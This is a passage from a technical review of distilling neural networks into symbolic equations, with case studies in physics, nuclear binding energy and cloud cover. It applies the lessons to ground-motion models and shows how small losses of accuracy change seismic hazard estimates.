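| 100 numbers, with random noise and a penalty | 4 | 57.8 |

The network with the penalty on size was the most accurate for the inverse-square force, but only one of its two formulas for that force was correct. The plain network with 100 numbers predicted about as well as the network with two, but gave half as many correct formulas. It probably spread the force over many numbers, so no two of them contained all of it. Tan and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which Vafa and colleagues trained networks on planetary orbits. Those networks predicted the orbits accurately, but symbolic regression on their predictions gave different force laws for different samples instead of Newton's.

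Even the correct formulas for the inverse-square force omit the mass of the particle it acts on. The first part of the network can return either a force or an acceleration, and the second part can adjust for the difference, so the predictions don't determine which one the first part returns. Ground-motion equations have the same ambiguity when they split the decay with distance into geometric spreading and anelastic attenuation.

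The graph network made the search possible because PySR could look for each part's formula separately. With a million candidates for each of two parts, separate searches have to cover two million formulas, while a search for the combined formula has to cover a trillion. Symbolic regression failed when applied directly to the particle data. A fully connected ground-motion network has no such parts, though splitting the search matters less with only four or five inputs. An additive network has separate parts, but a formula for one of its curves would depend on how training happened to divide the prediction between terms.

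In another test, Tan and colleagues used physics-informed networks, which are trained to satisfy a known differential equation as well as match the data. They trained each network on only ten data points, then ran 5,000 inputs from across the whole range through it and fitted an equation to the outputs.

| System | True solution | Distilled formula |
|---|---|---|
| Heat in a rod | *e*^(−1.974*t*) sin(3.142*x*) | *e*^(−1.981*t*) sin(3.144*x*) |
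| Wave on a string | sin(3.142*x*) cos(2.105*t*) | sin(3.147*x*) cos(2.105*t*) |
| Damped oscillator | 1.005 *e*^(−2*t*) cos(19.90*t* − 0.100) | *e*^(−2.000*t*) cos(19.625*t*) |

These matches are impressive, but the problems were easier than ground motion in two ways. First, the networks were trained with the governing equations, and no such equation exists for median PGA. Second, Tan and colleagues report the formula of length 13 for each system, which is the length of the true solutions for heat and waves, but nobody knows the right length for a ground-motion formula. The oscillator's true solution has length 17, so a formula of length 13 is too short to include its phase shift of 0.100.

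### When the equation does better than the network

The Lorenz system is a set of three linked equations that behave chaotically, so tiny errors grow until a forecast is useless. Tan and colleagues simulated one long trajectory, mixed its three variables into ten, and trained a network to predict how fast the ten would change. The middle part of the network used its own three coordinates, and PySR fitted formulas to that part. The formulas can't match the Lorenz equations term by term because the coordinates differ, but their solutions trace the same two-lobed shape.

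On a later stretch of the same trajectory, the mean squared error was 8.2 for the network and 15.7 for the equations. Retraining the outer layers around the equations reduced the equations' error to 12.7. All three errors are below 0.2% of the variance. But across 200 new trajectories with random starting points, the equations had much lower error than the network. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network had learned piecewise rules that suited only the trajectory it was trained on.

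The equations were more accurate than the network on new trajectories, but not faithful to it. The same could happen close to a large rupture, where a short equation's predictions might level off sensibly while the network's do not, and an engineer who read only the equation would miss the network's error.

### Fidelity near a single prediction

Unlike all of these physical systems, local explanations have no known answer, so they can only be compared with the network. LIME, a common method, approximates a network around one case with a weighted sum of the inputs. SLIME, which Fong and Motani introduced in 2025, instead uses a formula from symbolic regression and includes nearby real cases in the fit.

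Tan and colleagues compared the two methods on five cases from each of eight data sets. For house prices and concrete strength, they scored each explanation by its R² against the network's predictions at 500 new points around the case. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the explanation matches the predictions no better than their average there would.

SLIME scored higher than LIME in all ten cases, but its fidelity was often poor, with an R² that ranged from −0.74 to 0.81 and was below zero in four cases. LIME's R² was below zero in nine cases and as low as −74. A weighted sum fitted to points from the same neighbourhood is unlikely to do much worse than their average, so LIME was probably fitted, under its default settings, to a different, wider region. The comparison therefore exaggerates the gain from using formulas instead of straight lines.

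The house-price and concrete networks each had eight inputs. A ground-motion network with four inputs should be easier to approximate, and its predictions usually change smoothly with each input. A local formula could also help an engineer studying one scenario, such as a magnitude 7 earthquake at 10 km, see how the prediction would change at 8 km or on softer ground.

### A robot arm, with real measurements

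Most of these tests used simulated, noise-free data. Seabourne and Cicirello (2026), in *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems*, instead trained a network on 67 minutes of measurements from a six-joint industrial robot arm. The network predicts the torque at each joint from the arm's position, speed and acceleration. Like a ground-motion equation, it has parts with physical meanings, which here are the distribution of mass, the potential energy and the friction.

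They distilled each part separately using the same kind of sparse regression that Chen and colleagues used on earthquake recordings.

| Model | R² on measured torque |
|---|---|
| Network with physical parts | 88.8% |
| Equations for mass and energy, network for friction | 88.4% |
| Equations for all three | 81.5% |
| Ordinary fully connected network | 88.1% |

With equations for all three parts, the share of the variance left unexplained rose from 11.2% to 18.5%. Almost all of this loss of accuracy came from friction. The friction equation had two terms for each joint, one for the direction of rotation and one for the speed, and richer terms did not help.

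The equations for mass and energy lost little accuracy even though they had the wrong form. Seabourne and Cicirello knew that the true expressions consist mainly of sines and cosines of the joint angles, but used polynomials to keep the model fast. So an equation can be accurate over the range of the data without containing the right terms. These scores compare the equations with measured torque, so they measure accuracy and not fidelity.

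Friction in the robot arm vanishes when the arm is still, and Seabourne and Cicirello proved that this condition makes the split between the parts unique if the torque is known for every possible movement. Ground motion has no such condition to separate geometric spreading from anelastic attenuation.

### Language models that guide the search

Two papers use language models to narrow the search for formulas. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search*, got the best results when the language model chose only the variables, the operations and the depth of the search. PySR then searched for formulas, and the researchers selected among them by fixed numerical criteria. On 74 physics equations, this approach used 4.1% and 3.2% as many tokens (units of text) as two methods in which language models write the formulas themselves. It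 also found a formula for the life of lithium-ion batteries, for which the true formula is unknown, with an R² of 0.83 on 40 test cells. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MOT-SR*, let language models write the formulas and judged each by its length, its error in the middle of the data and its error at the edges. They used 58 simulated orbits to find a correction to a model of orbital motion. On 30 other orbits, the corrected model's accumulated error was about 27 times lower than that of an earlier language-model method.

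Neither paper distils a trained network, but both methods could use a network's predictions as data. Scoring the edges of the data separately would suit ground motion, because that is where the large, close earthquakes are. However, the language model was probably trained on many published ground-motion equations, and Xie and colleagues found that language models wrote familiar formulas almost perfectly but failed badly on unusual ones. If a distilled equation looks like BSSA14, the resemblance could come from the language model's training data instead of the network, so the search would be worth repeating without the language model.

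### Why an accurate equation can be unfaithful

It is tempting to compare a distilled equation with recordings and conclude that it represents the network if it does nearly as well. A short calculation shows why this doesn't work. Let *y* be the recorded log shaking, *f* the network's prediction and *g* the equation's, both from the same inputs. The equation's error is the network's error plus the disagreement between them:

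*y* − *g* = (*y* − *f*) + (*f* − *g*)

Squaring both sides and averaging over recordings gives

mean (*y* − *g*)² = mean (*y* − *f*)² + mean (*f* − *g*)² + 2 × mean [(*y* − *f*)(*f* − *g*)]

Suppose the network is the best possible predictor for its inputs. Its errors then average zero for every combination of magnitude, distance and site. The disagreement *f* − *g* is a fixed number for each combination, so the last term also averages zero. The equation's mean squared error is then the network's plus the mean squared disagreement.

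The table shows the results of applying this method to the fully connected network that was the benchmark for the additive network. The fully connected network had a root mean square error of 0.749.

| Typical disagreement with the network | As a factor | Equation's error | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.751 | 0.2% |
| 0.15 | 1.16 | 0.764 | 2% |
| 0.25 | 1.28 | 0.790 | 5% |
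| 0.50 | 1.65 | 0.901 | 20% |

Because the recordings scatter so widely, an equation that typically differs from the network by 16% has an error only 2% higher than the network's. The errors of two networks with the same design could easily differ by that much on a few test earthquakes.

The disagreement could also be concentrated close to large ruptures. If an equation matched the network exactly for 99% of recordings and differed from it by a factor of 4.5 for the other 1%, its typical disagreement would still be 0.15 and its error 0.764.

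Real networks are not the best possible predictors, which makes accuracy an even weaker guide to how closely two models agree. The first version of the additive network had an error of 0.735, lower than this benchmark's. If the benchmark had been the best possible predictor, the mean squared disagreement between the two would have been −0.02, which is impossible. So either the benchmark could have been better or the test earthquakes happened to favour the additive network.

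If the best possible predictor has an error of 0.72, a network with an error of 0.749 typically differs from it by 0.21. An equation with unrelated mistakes of the same size would fit recordings as well as the network does, also with an error of 0.749, but would typically differ from the network by 0.29, a factor of 1.34. An equation that matched the best predictor would be more accurate than the network and still typically differ from it by 0.21. In general, the disagreement between two models can be anything from the difference between their errors to the sum, which is 0.04 to 1.54 for errors of 0.749 and 0.790.

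It is far easier to measure the disagreement directly, since neither set of predictions has any scatter.

### A proposed test for a ground-motion network

The following procedure is a proposal, not an established method. The network that Sedaghati and Pezeshk trained on NGA-West2 would be a good subject because it has only four inputs and assumes no functional form. It is meant for magnitudes 3 to 8 and distances up to 300 km.

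The analyst should spread the scenarios evenly instead of reusing the inputs from the recordings. Most recordings come from earthquakes below magnitude 5, so an equation fitted to the network's predictions for them would match the network mainly for small earthquakes. With magnitudes spread evenly from 3 to 8, only 40% of the scenarios are below magnitude 5. Distances should be spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Between 1 and 300 km, this puts 40% of the scenarios within 10 km, compared with 3% if the spacing is even in kilometres.

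Some of these scenarios will have no recordings near them, so the network's predictions there are guesses. A simple rule would be to fit the equation only to scenarios where at least three earthquakes have recordings within half a magnitude unit and a factor of 1.5 in distance. The remaining scenarios can be used for a separate test.

PySR would then search for formulas that match the network on about 5,000 scenarios. Its default score can favor a formula with a large relative drop in error even if the remaining error is too high. A better method is to set an error limit in advance and choose the shortest formula that stays within it on scenarios not used in the search. A typical disagreement of 0.1 is a reasonable limit, since Ramos-Sepúlveda's equation generally came that close to the central NGA-East table. The analyst should also check that the chosen equation is closer to the network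 than an equation of the same form fitted directly to the recordings.

The true formula for ground motion is unknown, but an analyst can test the distillation method on artificial data generated from a known formula. The analyst would replace each recorded value in the database with BSSA14's prediction plus random scatter of realistic size, including a shared offset for each earthquake. A network trained on these values should learn BSSA14, so distilling it would show which terms the method can recover. If the method failed to recover the anelastic term even here, the term's absence from the equation distilled from the real data would be very weak evidence against it.

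The analyst would next map where the equation and the network disagree. This means dividing the scenarios into cells, perhaps half a magnitude unit wide and covering a factor of two in distance, and reporting the average difference and its typical size in each. The worst cells matter more than the overall figure. A separate map for soft soil would show whether the equation fails to reproduce how soft soil amplifies strong shaking less than weak shaking.

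Slopes need checking too, because two curves can be close together and still rise and fall at different rates. If the difference between the network and the equation is a ripple of amplitude 0.05 that repeats with each unit of ln *R*, their slopes differ by up to 0.31. The whole spreading slope in BSSA14 at magnitude 6.5 is −0.75. Software can calculate a network's slope with respect to any input exactly. The comparison should use the total slope with distance.

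The analyst should repeat all of this with retrained networks. Training twenty networks, each from different random weights and on a different random selection of earthquakes, and running five searches on each would produce 100 equations. SymTorch's particle searches took about ten minutes each on a laptop chip, so 100 similar searches would take about 17 hours for one intensity measure. If a term appears in all five searches for one network but in few of the other networks, it is probably due to chance in that network's training, whereas variation among searches of the same network is due to chance in the search. The analyst should compare what the terms do as well as how they look, because different formulas can be algebraically the same.

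Retraining also shows how closely an equation should match a network. If the 20 networks typically differ from each other by 0.1, an equation that matches one of them to within 0.02 is mostly reproducing features specific to that network. An equation fitted to the average of all 20 would be more useful to a hazard analyst, though it would no longer explain any single network.

Finally, the analyst should compare the equation with the network in the scenarios left out of the fit, such as a magnitude 8 earthquake at 5 km. If they disagree, the equation can't be used to predict how the network extrapolates. This comparison doesn't show whether either is accurate. That requires testing both on earthquakes that weren't used to develop either one, as Sedaghati and Pezeshk did with Ridgecrest and Turkey.

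## Accuracy lost when networks were reduced to formulas in nuclear physics and climate modelling

Nuclear physicists and climate modellers also use short formulas whose terms stand for physical effects, and both have compared such formulas with neural networks. In nuclear physics, one team's conversion of a trained network into a formula raised the typical error more than sixfold. In climate modelling, an equation for cloud cover came much closer to the networks' accuracy, but its developers fitted it to data rather than to a network.

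### The Bethe-Weizsäcker formula

The binding energy of a nucleus is the energy needed to separate it into its protons and neutrons. Physicists have estimated it since the 1930s with the Bethe-Weizsäcker formula, which treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid. *Z* is the number of protons, *N* the number of neutrons and *A* their total. The table applies the formula to lead-208, which has 82 protons and 126 neutrons, using common textbook coefficients in millions of electronvolts (MeV).

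| Term | Expression | Lead-208 (MeV) |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 15.8 *A* | +3,286.4 |
| Surface | −18.3 *A*^(2/3) | −642.4 |
| Coulomb | −0.714 *Z*(*Z* − 1)/*A*^(1/3) | −800.4 |
| Asymmetry | −23.2 (*N* − *Z*)²/*A* | −215.9 |
| Pairing | +12/√*A* | +0.8 |
| Total | | 1,628.5 |

Each particle attracts only its neighbours, so the volume term is proportional to *A*. Particles at the surface have fewer neighbours, so the surface term subtracts the missing attraction. The Coulomb term accounts for the electrical repulsion between protons. Protons and neutrons fill separate sets of energy levels, so a large excess of either forces some particles into higher levels, which raises the nucleus's energy. The pairing term is positive when *N* and *Z* are both even, negative when both are odd, and otherwise zero.

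The measured binding energy of lead-208 is 1,636.4 MeV, about 8 MeV higher than the formula's value. The formula has no term for shells, the groups of energy levels that protons and neutrons fill. A nucleus is unusually tightly bound when its outermost shell is full, which happens at "magic" numbers of protons or neutrons such as 50, 82 and 126. Lead-208 has 82 protons and 126 neutrons, so it is magic in both.

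### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

An ordinary network has an adjustable weight on each connection and a fixed curve in each node. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network has an adjustable curve on each connection, and its nodes only add. With two inputs and two hidden nodes, it calculates

output = Φ₁[φ₁₁(*N*) + φ₁₂(*Z*)] + Φ₂[φ₂₁(*N*) + φ₂₂(*Z*)]

where training determines all six curves. Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, illustrate the idea with sin(*x* + *y*²). The connection from *x* can learn a straight line and the one from *y* a parabola. A node adds them, and the next connection learns a sine. Products take more connections, because the network has to build *xy* from sums, for example as [(*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²]/4. Some versions therefore include nodes that multiply.

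Each curve is usually a spline, a chain of short polynomial pieces. To get a formula, a program distils the network one curve at a time. It compares each trained curve with a library of elementary functions, such as powers, exponentials and logarithms, and substitutes the one that fits best. Each search is easy because it involves a single variable, but a small misfit in an early curve changes the input to the later ones.

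The formula is readable only if few connections remain. Bagrow and Bongard put a gate on each connection and penalised open gates during training, much as in the symbolic networks described earlier. They found that gates alone were not enough, but when training could also choose the number of layers, the networks became substantially smaller and were at least as accurate.

### A formula for binding energies

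Liu, Lei and Ren (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold networks in nuclear binding energy prediction*, trained several such networks on a standard table of nuclear masses. (This is not the Liu group that built the symbolic network for ground motion.) Their most accurate network has 11 inputs, including the distance to the nearest magic number, and a root mean square error of 0.26 MeV. The formula came from a smaller network with only *N* and *Z* as inputs.

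| Model | Nuclei | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| Network with 11 inputs | 3,456, light and heavy | 0.26 MeV |
| Network with *N* and *Z* | 3,456, light and heavy | 0.87 MeV |
| Pruned network with *N* and *Z* | *N* and *Z* even, at least 30 of each | 0.66 MeV |
| Formula from the pruned network | *N* and *Z* even, at least 30 of each | 4.2 MeV |

Restricting the data to even numbers removed the pairing effect, which might otherwise have put sine functions into the formula. Pruning then reduced the hidden nodes from five to two, leaving six curves. Replacing these curves with elementary functions raised the error from 0.66 to 4.2 MeV.

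Liu and colleagues call the increase marginal and note that 4.2 MeV is less than 1% of the binding energy. The percentage is a lenient test because binding energy is nearly proportional to *A*, and multiplying *A* by 8.2 MeV already comes within about 10% for most of these nuclei. They don't give the Bethe-Weizsäcker formula's error for the same nuclei, which is needed to tell whether the new formula improves on it.

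The formula lost accuracy mostly by failing to capture shell structure. Its errors are notably larger than the network's near the magic numbers 50, 82 and 126. The network had no input for shells but had learned their effects as small bends in its curves, which the formula's smooth elementary functions flattened. However, the formula behaved more steadily than the network for isotopes outside the data, where the network's splines continue their last polynomial piece.

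### Which classical terms survived

With rounded coefficients, the published formula is

binding energy = 9.88 *A* + 1.56 (*N* − *Z*) − 0.0602 *Z*² − [0.537 (*N* − 1.06)^(2/3) − 2.93 (*Z* + 6.26)^(2/3) + 11.8]² − 13.1

Liu and colleagues match the first three terms to volume, asymmetry and Coulomb repulsion, and the squared bracket to the surface, but the match is loose. The classical asymmetry term is quadratic and always lowers the binding energy, whereas theirs is linear and raises it as *N* − *Z* grows. The first two terms sum to 11.44 *N* + 8.32 *Z*, and any such sum can be rewritten as a multiple of *A* plus a multiple of *N* − *Z*, so the volume and asymmetry labels come from how the terms were grouped. The Coulomb term has the right sign and rises with *Z*², but it lacks the division by *A*^(1/3), and for lead-208 it is half the classical size.

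Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the expression may not be unique, because *N* and *Z* rise together in known nuclei. The published formula also seems to contain a misprint, since it gives a binding energy of 622 MeV for lead-208, about 1,000 MeV too low. Replacing the 2/3 powers with the cube roots mentioned in the accompanying text gives 1,704 MeV, which is closer but still 68 MeV too high. It would be best to get the correct version from the formula's developers before using it.

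### Recovering the Gell-Mann–Okubo formula

A case with a known answer shows how much freedom there can be in naming terms. Baryons are particles made of three quarks, and physicists sort them into families using two quantum numbers, hypercharge *Y* and isospin *I*. In the 1960s, Gell-Mann and Okubo proposed a formula for the masses within a family:

*M* = *c* + *aY* + *b*[*I*(*I* + 1) − *Y*²/4]

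He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering the Gell-Mann-Okubo Formula with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, report recovering an equivalent of this formula for two families, the octet and the decuplet. The decuplet has only four distinct masses, 1,232, 1,385, 1,533 and 1,672 MeV. They copied each one 1,000 times to stabilise the training, which adds no information. After pruning and symbol matching, the network gave a sum of four squares, which expands to

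*M* = −8.67 *Y*² − 174.21 *Y* + 20.66 *I*² + 6.65 *I* + 1,358.48

This matches all four masses to within about 1 MeV. But in the decuplet, *Y* always equals 2*I* − 2, so the expression is really a quadratic in *Y* with three independent coefficients. An ordinary quadratic fit does equally well, because the four masses are almost evenly spaced. The relation between *Y* and *I* also means that one can move terms from one to the other without changing any prediction. He and colleagues used this relation to rewrite the result as

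*M* = −90.51 *Y*² − 672.27 *Y* + 348.03 *I*(*I* + 1) + 689.73

The Gell-Mann–Okubo formula requires the coefficient of *Y*² to be −1/4 times that of *I*(*I* + 1). The ratio is −0.26 in the rewritten version and −0.42 if one groups the original expression in the same way without using the relation. Both versions give the same masses and depart from the Gell-Mann–Okubo form by the same amount, −3.5 *Y*². The rewritten ratio is closer to −1/4 only because the rewriting made the other coefficients larger, so the departure is smaller relative to them. Someone who didn't already know the formula would have had no reason to choose the rewritten version.

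When *Y* = 2*I* − 2, the Gell-Mann–Okubo formula reduces to a straight line in *Y*. He and colleagues also trained a network on noisy copies of the three lighter masses and report that the resulting line predicted the fourth mass accurately. The network was not needed for this, because an ordinary straight-line fit to the three central values gives 1,684 MeV, which is 0.7% too high.

### An equation for cloud cover

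A climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes perhaps 80 km wide. Clouds are too small to simulate individually, so the model estimates the cloudy fraction of each box from average conditions such as humidity. In *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023) looked for a better formula using global simulations on a 2.5 km grid, averaged to 80 km.

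They trained networks that added one input at a time, always the one that improved the fit most. The first five were relative humidity (RH), cloud ice, cloud water, temperature (*T*) and the change in RH with height. They then used the formula search PySR to fit equations in these five inputs to 5,000 samples of the simulation data. They therefore used the networks to select the inputs, not to supply the values the equations had to match. Under the definition used here, the equation is a direct fit and its error measures accuracy, not fidelity, although *Distilling Machine Learning's Added Value* (Beucler, Grundner and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a symbolic distillation of the networks.

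The chosen equation is a sum of three parts, which the model limits to between 0 and 1:

cloud fraction = *I*₁ + *I*₂ + *I*₃

*I*₁ = *a*₁ + *a*₂ ΔRH + *a*₃ Δ*T* + ½*a*₄ ΔRH² + ½*a*₅ Δ*T*² ΔRH

*I*₂ = *a*₆³ (*G* + 1.5 *a*₇) *G*²

*I*₃ = −1/(water/*a*₈ + ice/*a*₉ + *ε*)

ΔRH and Δ*T* are departures from average relative humidity and temperature, and *G* is the change in relative humidity per kilometre of height. *I*₁ increases cloud cover when the air is moist and cold. *I*₃ removes most of the cloud when there is little water or ice. *I*₂ peaks where relative humidity falls with height by 2 per kilometre, or 20 percentage points in 100 metres, and there it adds 80 percentage points of cloud. Such drops occur above marine stratocumulus, the thin sheets of low cloud over cool oceans that climate models often miss.

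### Error against complexity

Grundner and colleagues plotted each model's error against its number of adjustable parameters. The best models form a curve called the Pareto front. A model is on this curve if no other model has lower error or fewer parameters without being worse on the other measure. GP-GOMEA in the table is another formula-search program. The parameter counts for the networks are approximate, and the five-input network's error is calculated from its R² of 0.962.

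| Model | Parameters | Mean squared error | Root mean square error, percentage points of cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP-GOMEA equation | 9 | 159.8 | 12.6 |
| Shorter PySR equation | 10 | 107.0 | 10.3 |
| Chosen PySR equation | 11 | 104.0 | 10.2 |
| Longer PySR equation | 19 | 104.3 | 10.2 |
| Network with the same five inputs | 1,000 | 66 | 8.1 |
| Network with 24 inputs | 10,000 | 30.5 | 5.5 |

The 11 parameters become ten coefficients when the equation is written in physical units. The 19-parameter equation is not on the curve because the chosen equation is shorter and slightly more accurate. By comparison, Beucler and colleagues report errors as large as 25 percentage points for the climate model's existing scheme, even after retuning it to the same data.

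Going from the 24-input network to the equation adds 73 to the mean squared error. Comparison with the five-input network shows that about 35 of that comes from using fewer inputs and about 38 from using a formula instead of a network. Comparing the equation only with the 24-input network would have made the increase in error from using a formula look about twice as large as it is.

The curve depends on how one measures complexity. Grundner and colleagues point out that *ax* and sin(exp(*ax*)) are equally complex if one counts only parameters. Average error can also understate a term's value. Removing *I*₂ and retuning the rest raises the mean squared error by only 18, compared with 119 for *I*₃ and 1,300 for *I*₁, yet *I*₂ detects marine stratocumulus.

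### Seven physical conditions

Grundner and colleagues wanted the equation to satisfy seven conditions:

- Cloud cover stays between 0 and 100%.
- Air without cloud water or ice has no cloud.
- Cloud cover does not fall as relative humidity rises.
- It does not fall as cloud water increases.
- It does not fall as cloud ice increases.
- It does not rise with temperature.
- It changes smoothly.

The researchers built the first two conditions into the calculation and used the others mainly to choose among about 600 equations. The chosen equation violated the humidity condition in about 1% of samples, where the air was dry. They found where the equation's slope changed sign and set a minimum humidity at that point, which fixed the violation without increasing the error. Their 24-input network violated the same condition above 95% humidity, and they say a similar repair would be difficult.

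The equation still does not always meet the condition that cloud cover should fall as temperature rises. Its slope with temperature is *a*₃ + *a*₅ Δ*T* ΔRH. With the published coefficients, this becomes positive at 22 °C once relative humidity exceeds 89%, conditions that are common in the tropics. The simulations do not always meet the condition either. When Grundner and colleagues grouped data with similar values of the other main inputs, cloud cover fell with temperature in only 78% of the groups.

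### Transfer to new data

Grundner and colleagues also applied the models to ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a forecasting model. Every model did badly without retuning, with an R² below 0.15. They then retuned each one on a single column of air at a single time. With so little data, the short equation did best, and its mean squared error fell to 148, compared with 200 for the best networks. But the five- and six-input networks overtook it when retuned on data from 32 points in time in that column, and with far more data the models ranked exactly as they had on the simulations.

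In the process, the thresholds for cloud water and ice became about six times larger, and *a*₆ halved, which shrinks *I*₂ by 87.5%. Removing *I*₂ altogether made no difference to the error on ERA5.

In *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery* (2025), Grundner, Beucler and colleagues put the equation into a working climate model. They retuned its ten coefficients and 14 other settings, then simulated 20 years. The error in average cloud cover was 9.9 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for the old scheme tuned by the same method. Over the Southern Ocean, where low cloud is common, the error fell by 76%. They did not run a network in the climate model, so the test does not show how the equation compares with a network in use. Their article omits the square on temperature in the *a*₅ term, although the coefficient's units require it.

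### Monsoon rainfall, a less predictable target

Rainfall is harder to predict than cloud cover. Ferretti, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Equations for the Thermodynamics of South Asian Monsoon Precipitation*, used ERA5 to predict rainfall over three-hour periods. Their full network, with about 53,000 parameters, had an R² of 0.58. A reduced network, which first condensed each vertical profile of the air into one number, scored 0.50. Their best equation used those numbers as inputs and scored 0.42. Here too, they fitted the equation to the rainfall data, not to the network's predictions.

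Ferretti and colleagues state that the equation recovers about 85% of the network's skill, but this figure is relative to the reduced network. The equation recovers 72% of the full network's skill. As with cloud cover, about half of the loss came from simplifying the inputs and half from replacing the reduced network with the formula.

The atmospheric part of the equation depends on the larger of a moisture term and an instability term. This structure appeared in all three runs of the search, and replacing it with sums of the two terms lowered the R² from 0.32 to 0.31 or 0.27. A form that recurs and fits better than its alternatives has stronger support than one rearranged to match a known formula.

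### What carries over to ground motion

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network would suit much of a ground-motion equation. A single curve could learn geometric spreading with near-source saturation, because ln √(*R*² + *h*²) depends only on distance when *h* is fixed. Spreading that varies with magnitude would need a multiplication node or extra connections. An analyst could replace the curves with formulas one at a time and compare the output with the original network's each time. If one curve accounted for most of the disagreement, it could remain a spline, as the robot-arm researchers kept a network for friction.

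The cloud and rainfall studies also suggest training a network on exactly the inputs that the equation uses. Otherwise, accuracy lost because the equation lacks an input, such as basin depth, would seem to be lost because of the equation's form. The ambiguity in naming terms also applies to ground-motion equations, where the two distance terms can stand in for each other, as can protons and neutrons, or hypercharge and isospin, in nuclear physics.

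A formula's loss of accuracy is easier to see in nuclear physics and climate modelling than in ground-motion data. Physicists know most binding energies precisely, and the small-scale simulations give cloud cover directly. Because the nuclear network's error was only 0.66 MeV, a formula with an error of 4.2 MeV must typically differ from it by at least 3.5 MeV. Recorded shaking is noisier, so a moderate disagreement with the network would barely raise the error, as calculated earlier. Rainfall is also noisy, but Ferretti and colleagues had about 1.4 million test samples in which to detect a loss, though neighbouring samples are not independent. The additive ground-motion network had about 144 test earthquakes.

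The scatter in recorded shaking also gives seismologists a better reason than climate modellers have to fit a formula to a network's predictions instead of the data. The 24-input network explained about 98% of the variation in simulated cloud cover, so a formula search could work directly on the simulated data. With recorded shaking, a weak term might be easier to find in a network's smooth predictions.

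## What lost accuracy does to a hazard estimate

A loss of accuracy that barely shows in a test can still change a hazard estimate considerably. An engineer designing a dam has to consider shaking several times stronger than the median, and the chance of such shaking is highly sensitive to both the median and sigma.

### One site and one earthquake a century

Consider a site with one source nearby, which produces one damaging earthquake a century, always with the same magnitude and at the same distance. The median PGA at the site is 0.20 g and the scatter is lognormal, so the logarithms of PGA follow a bell curve. PSHA, which normally adds up many possible earthquakes, then has only one term. The yearly rate at which PGA exceeds a level *a* is

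rate = 0.01 × [1 − Φ(*z*)], where *z* = (ln *a* − ln 0.20)/sigma

and Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations.

The example uses two sigmas, 0.749 and 0.790, which are the typical test errors of Sreenath and colleagues' fully connected and additive networks. Both are averages over all kinds of earthquakes and intensity measures, so they illustrate a 5% loss of accuracy but don't describe PGA at a real site. At 1.0 g, *z* is 2.15 (1.609/0.749) with the lower sigma and 2.04 (1.609/0.790) with the higher one.

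The last row of the table shows a different kind of error. Sigma stays at 0.749, but the equation predicts a median of 0.16 g for this earthquake, which is 20% too low. Its medians for all other earthquakes are correct.

| Case | Median | Sigma | Chance of exceeding 0.6 g | Yearly rate | Chance of exceeding 1.0 g | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower sigma | 0.20 g | 0.749 | 7.1% | 0.00071 | 1.6% | 0.00016 |
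| Higher sigma | 0.20 g | 0.790 | 8.2% | 0.00082 | 2.1% | 0.00021 |
| Median too low | 0.16 g | 0.749 | 3.9% | 0.00039 | 0.7% | 0.00007 |

The higher sigma raises the rate by 15% at 0.6 g, by nearly a third at 1.0 g and by 69% at 2.0 g. *A Non-ergodic Effective Amplitude Ground-Motion Model for California* (2021) explains that the scatter controls the slope of the hazard curve, so it matters most for rare, strong shaking. The low median has a larger effect at 1.0 g, cutting the rate by more than half, from once in about 6,300 years to once in about 13,900. This error is more dangerous because it understates the hazard.

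Engineers often read a hazard curve the other way round, by choosing a rate and looking up the shaking. The level exceeded on average once in 2,500 years is 0.74 g in the first case, 0.80 g with the higher sigma and 0.59 g with the low median. These changes, 7% and 20%, are smaller than the changes in rate, but a structure designed for 0.59 g would be noticeably weaker than one designed for 0.74 g.

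At real sites, sigma for large earthquakes is usually lower than in this example, which makes the rates at 1.0 g lower but more sensitive to errors in sigma and the median. With BSSA14's value of 0.61, a 5% increase in sigma would raise the rate by about half, and the low median would cut it by about two-thirds. Most sites also have several sources. A higher sigma affects all of them, whereas a local error affects only the earthquakes for which the equation is wrong. If the earthquake in the example caused only half of the exceedances of 1.0 g, the low median would reduce the total rate by 27%.

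### Why test scores barely register a local error

If the 20% underprediction affected 1% of the test recordings and the equation were otherwise as accurate as the network, the typical error would rise only from 0.7490 to 0.7493. This equation would therefore score far better on the test than one with a typical error of 0.790, even though its rate at 1.0 g is less than half the correct rate.

Sreenath and colleagues trained six versions of their revised additive network. The version trained with ordinary squared error had the lowest overall test error but the highest error for earthquakes of magnitude 7.8 and above within 20 km.

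| Additive network | Mean squared error, all test recordings | Mean squared error, magnitude 7.8 and above within 20 km |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary squared error | 0.602 | 1.161 |
| Weighted version that the team chose | 0.624 | 0.672 |

The ordinary version predicted too little shaking close to large ruptures. The two errors there differ by 0.49, about what a uniform underprediction by a factor of two would add. At the example site, halving the median would lower the chance of exceeding 1.0 g from 1.6% to 0.1%. The errors differed by about the same amount when the team trained the networks without the recordings made close to large ruptures, but both differences are based on only a few earthquakes.

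Some scores can rank a wrong model above the correct one. In *Empirical Evaluation of Hierarchical Ground-Motion Models*, Mak, Clements and Schorlemmer (2017) constructed an example with four earthquakes, one of which shook the ground 1.5 times as hard as expected and supplied 50 of the 80 recordings. A widely used score that treats recordings as independent was better for a model with predictions 19% too high than for the correct model. A score that accounts for the offset shared by all recordings of an earthquake was better for the correct model, but only slightly (61.2 against 61.5, where lower is better). Mak and colleagues also warn that a model that always predicts too much can score the same as one that always predicts too little, although the two would affect a hazard study very differently.

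More recordings of the same earthquake don't solve this problem. With a tau of 0.35, the average offset of ten earthquakes is uncertain by 0.35/√10, or 0.11, so about ten well-recorded earthquakes of the right size and distance would be needed to show a 20% error clearly. Mak and colleagues found only 13 main shocks, spread over magnitudes 5 to 7.2, that were newer than the models they were testing and had recordings within 40 km.

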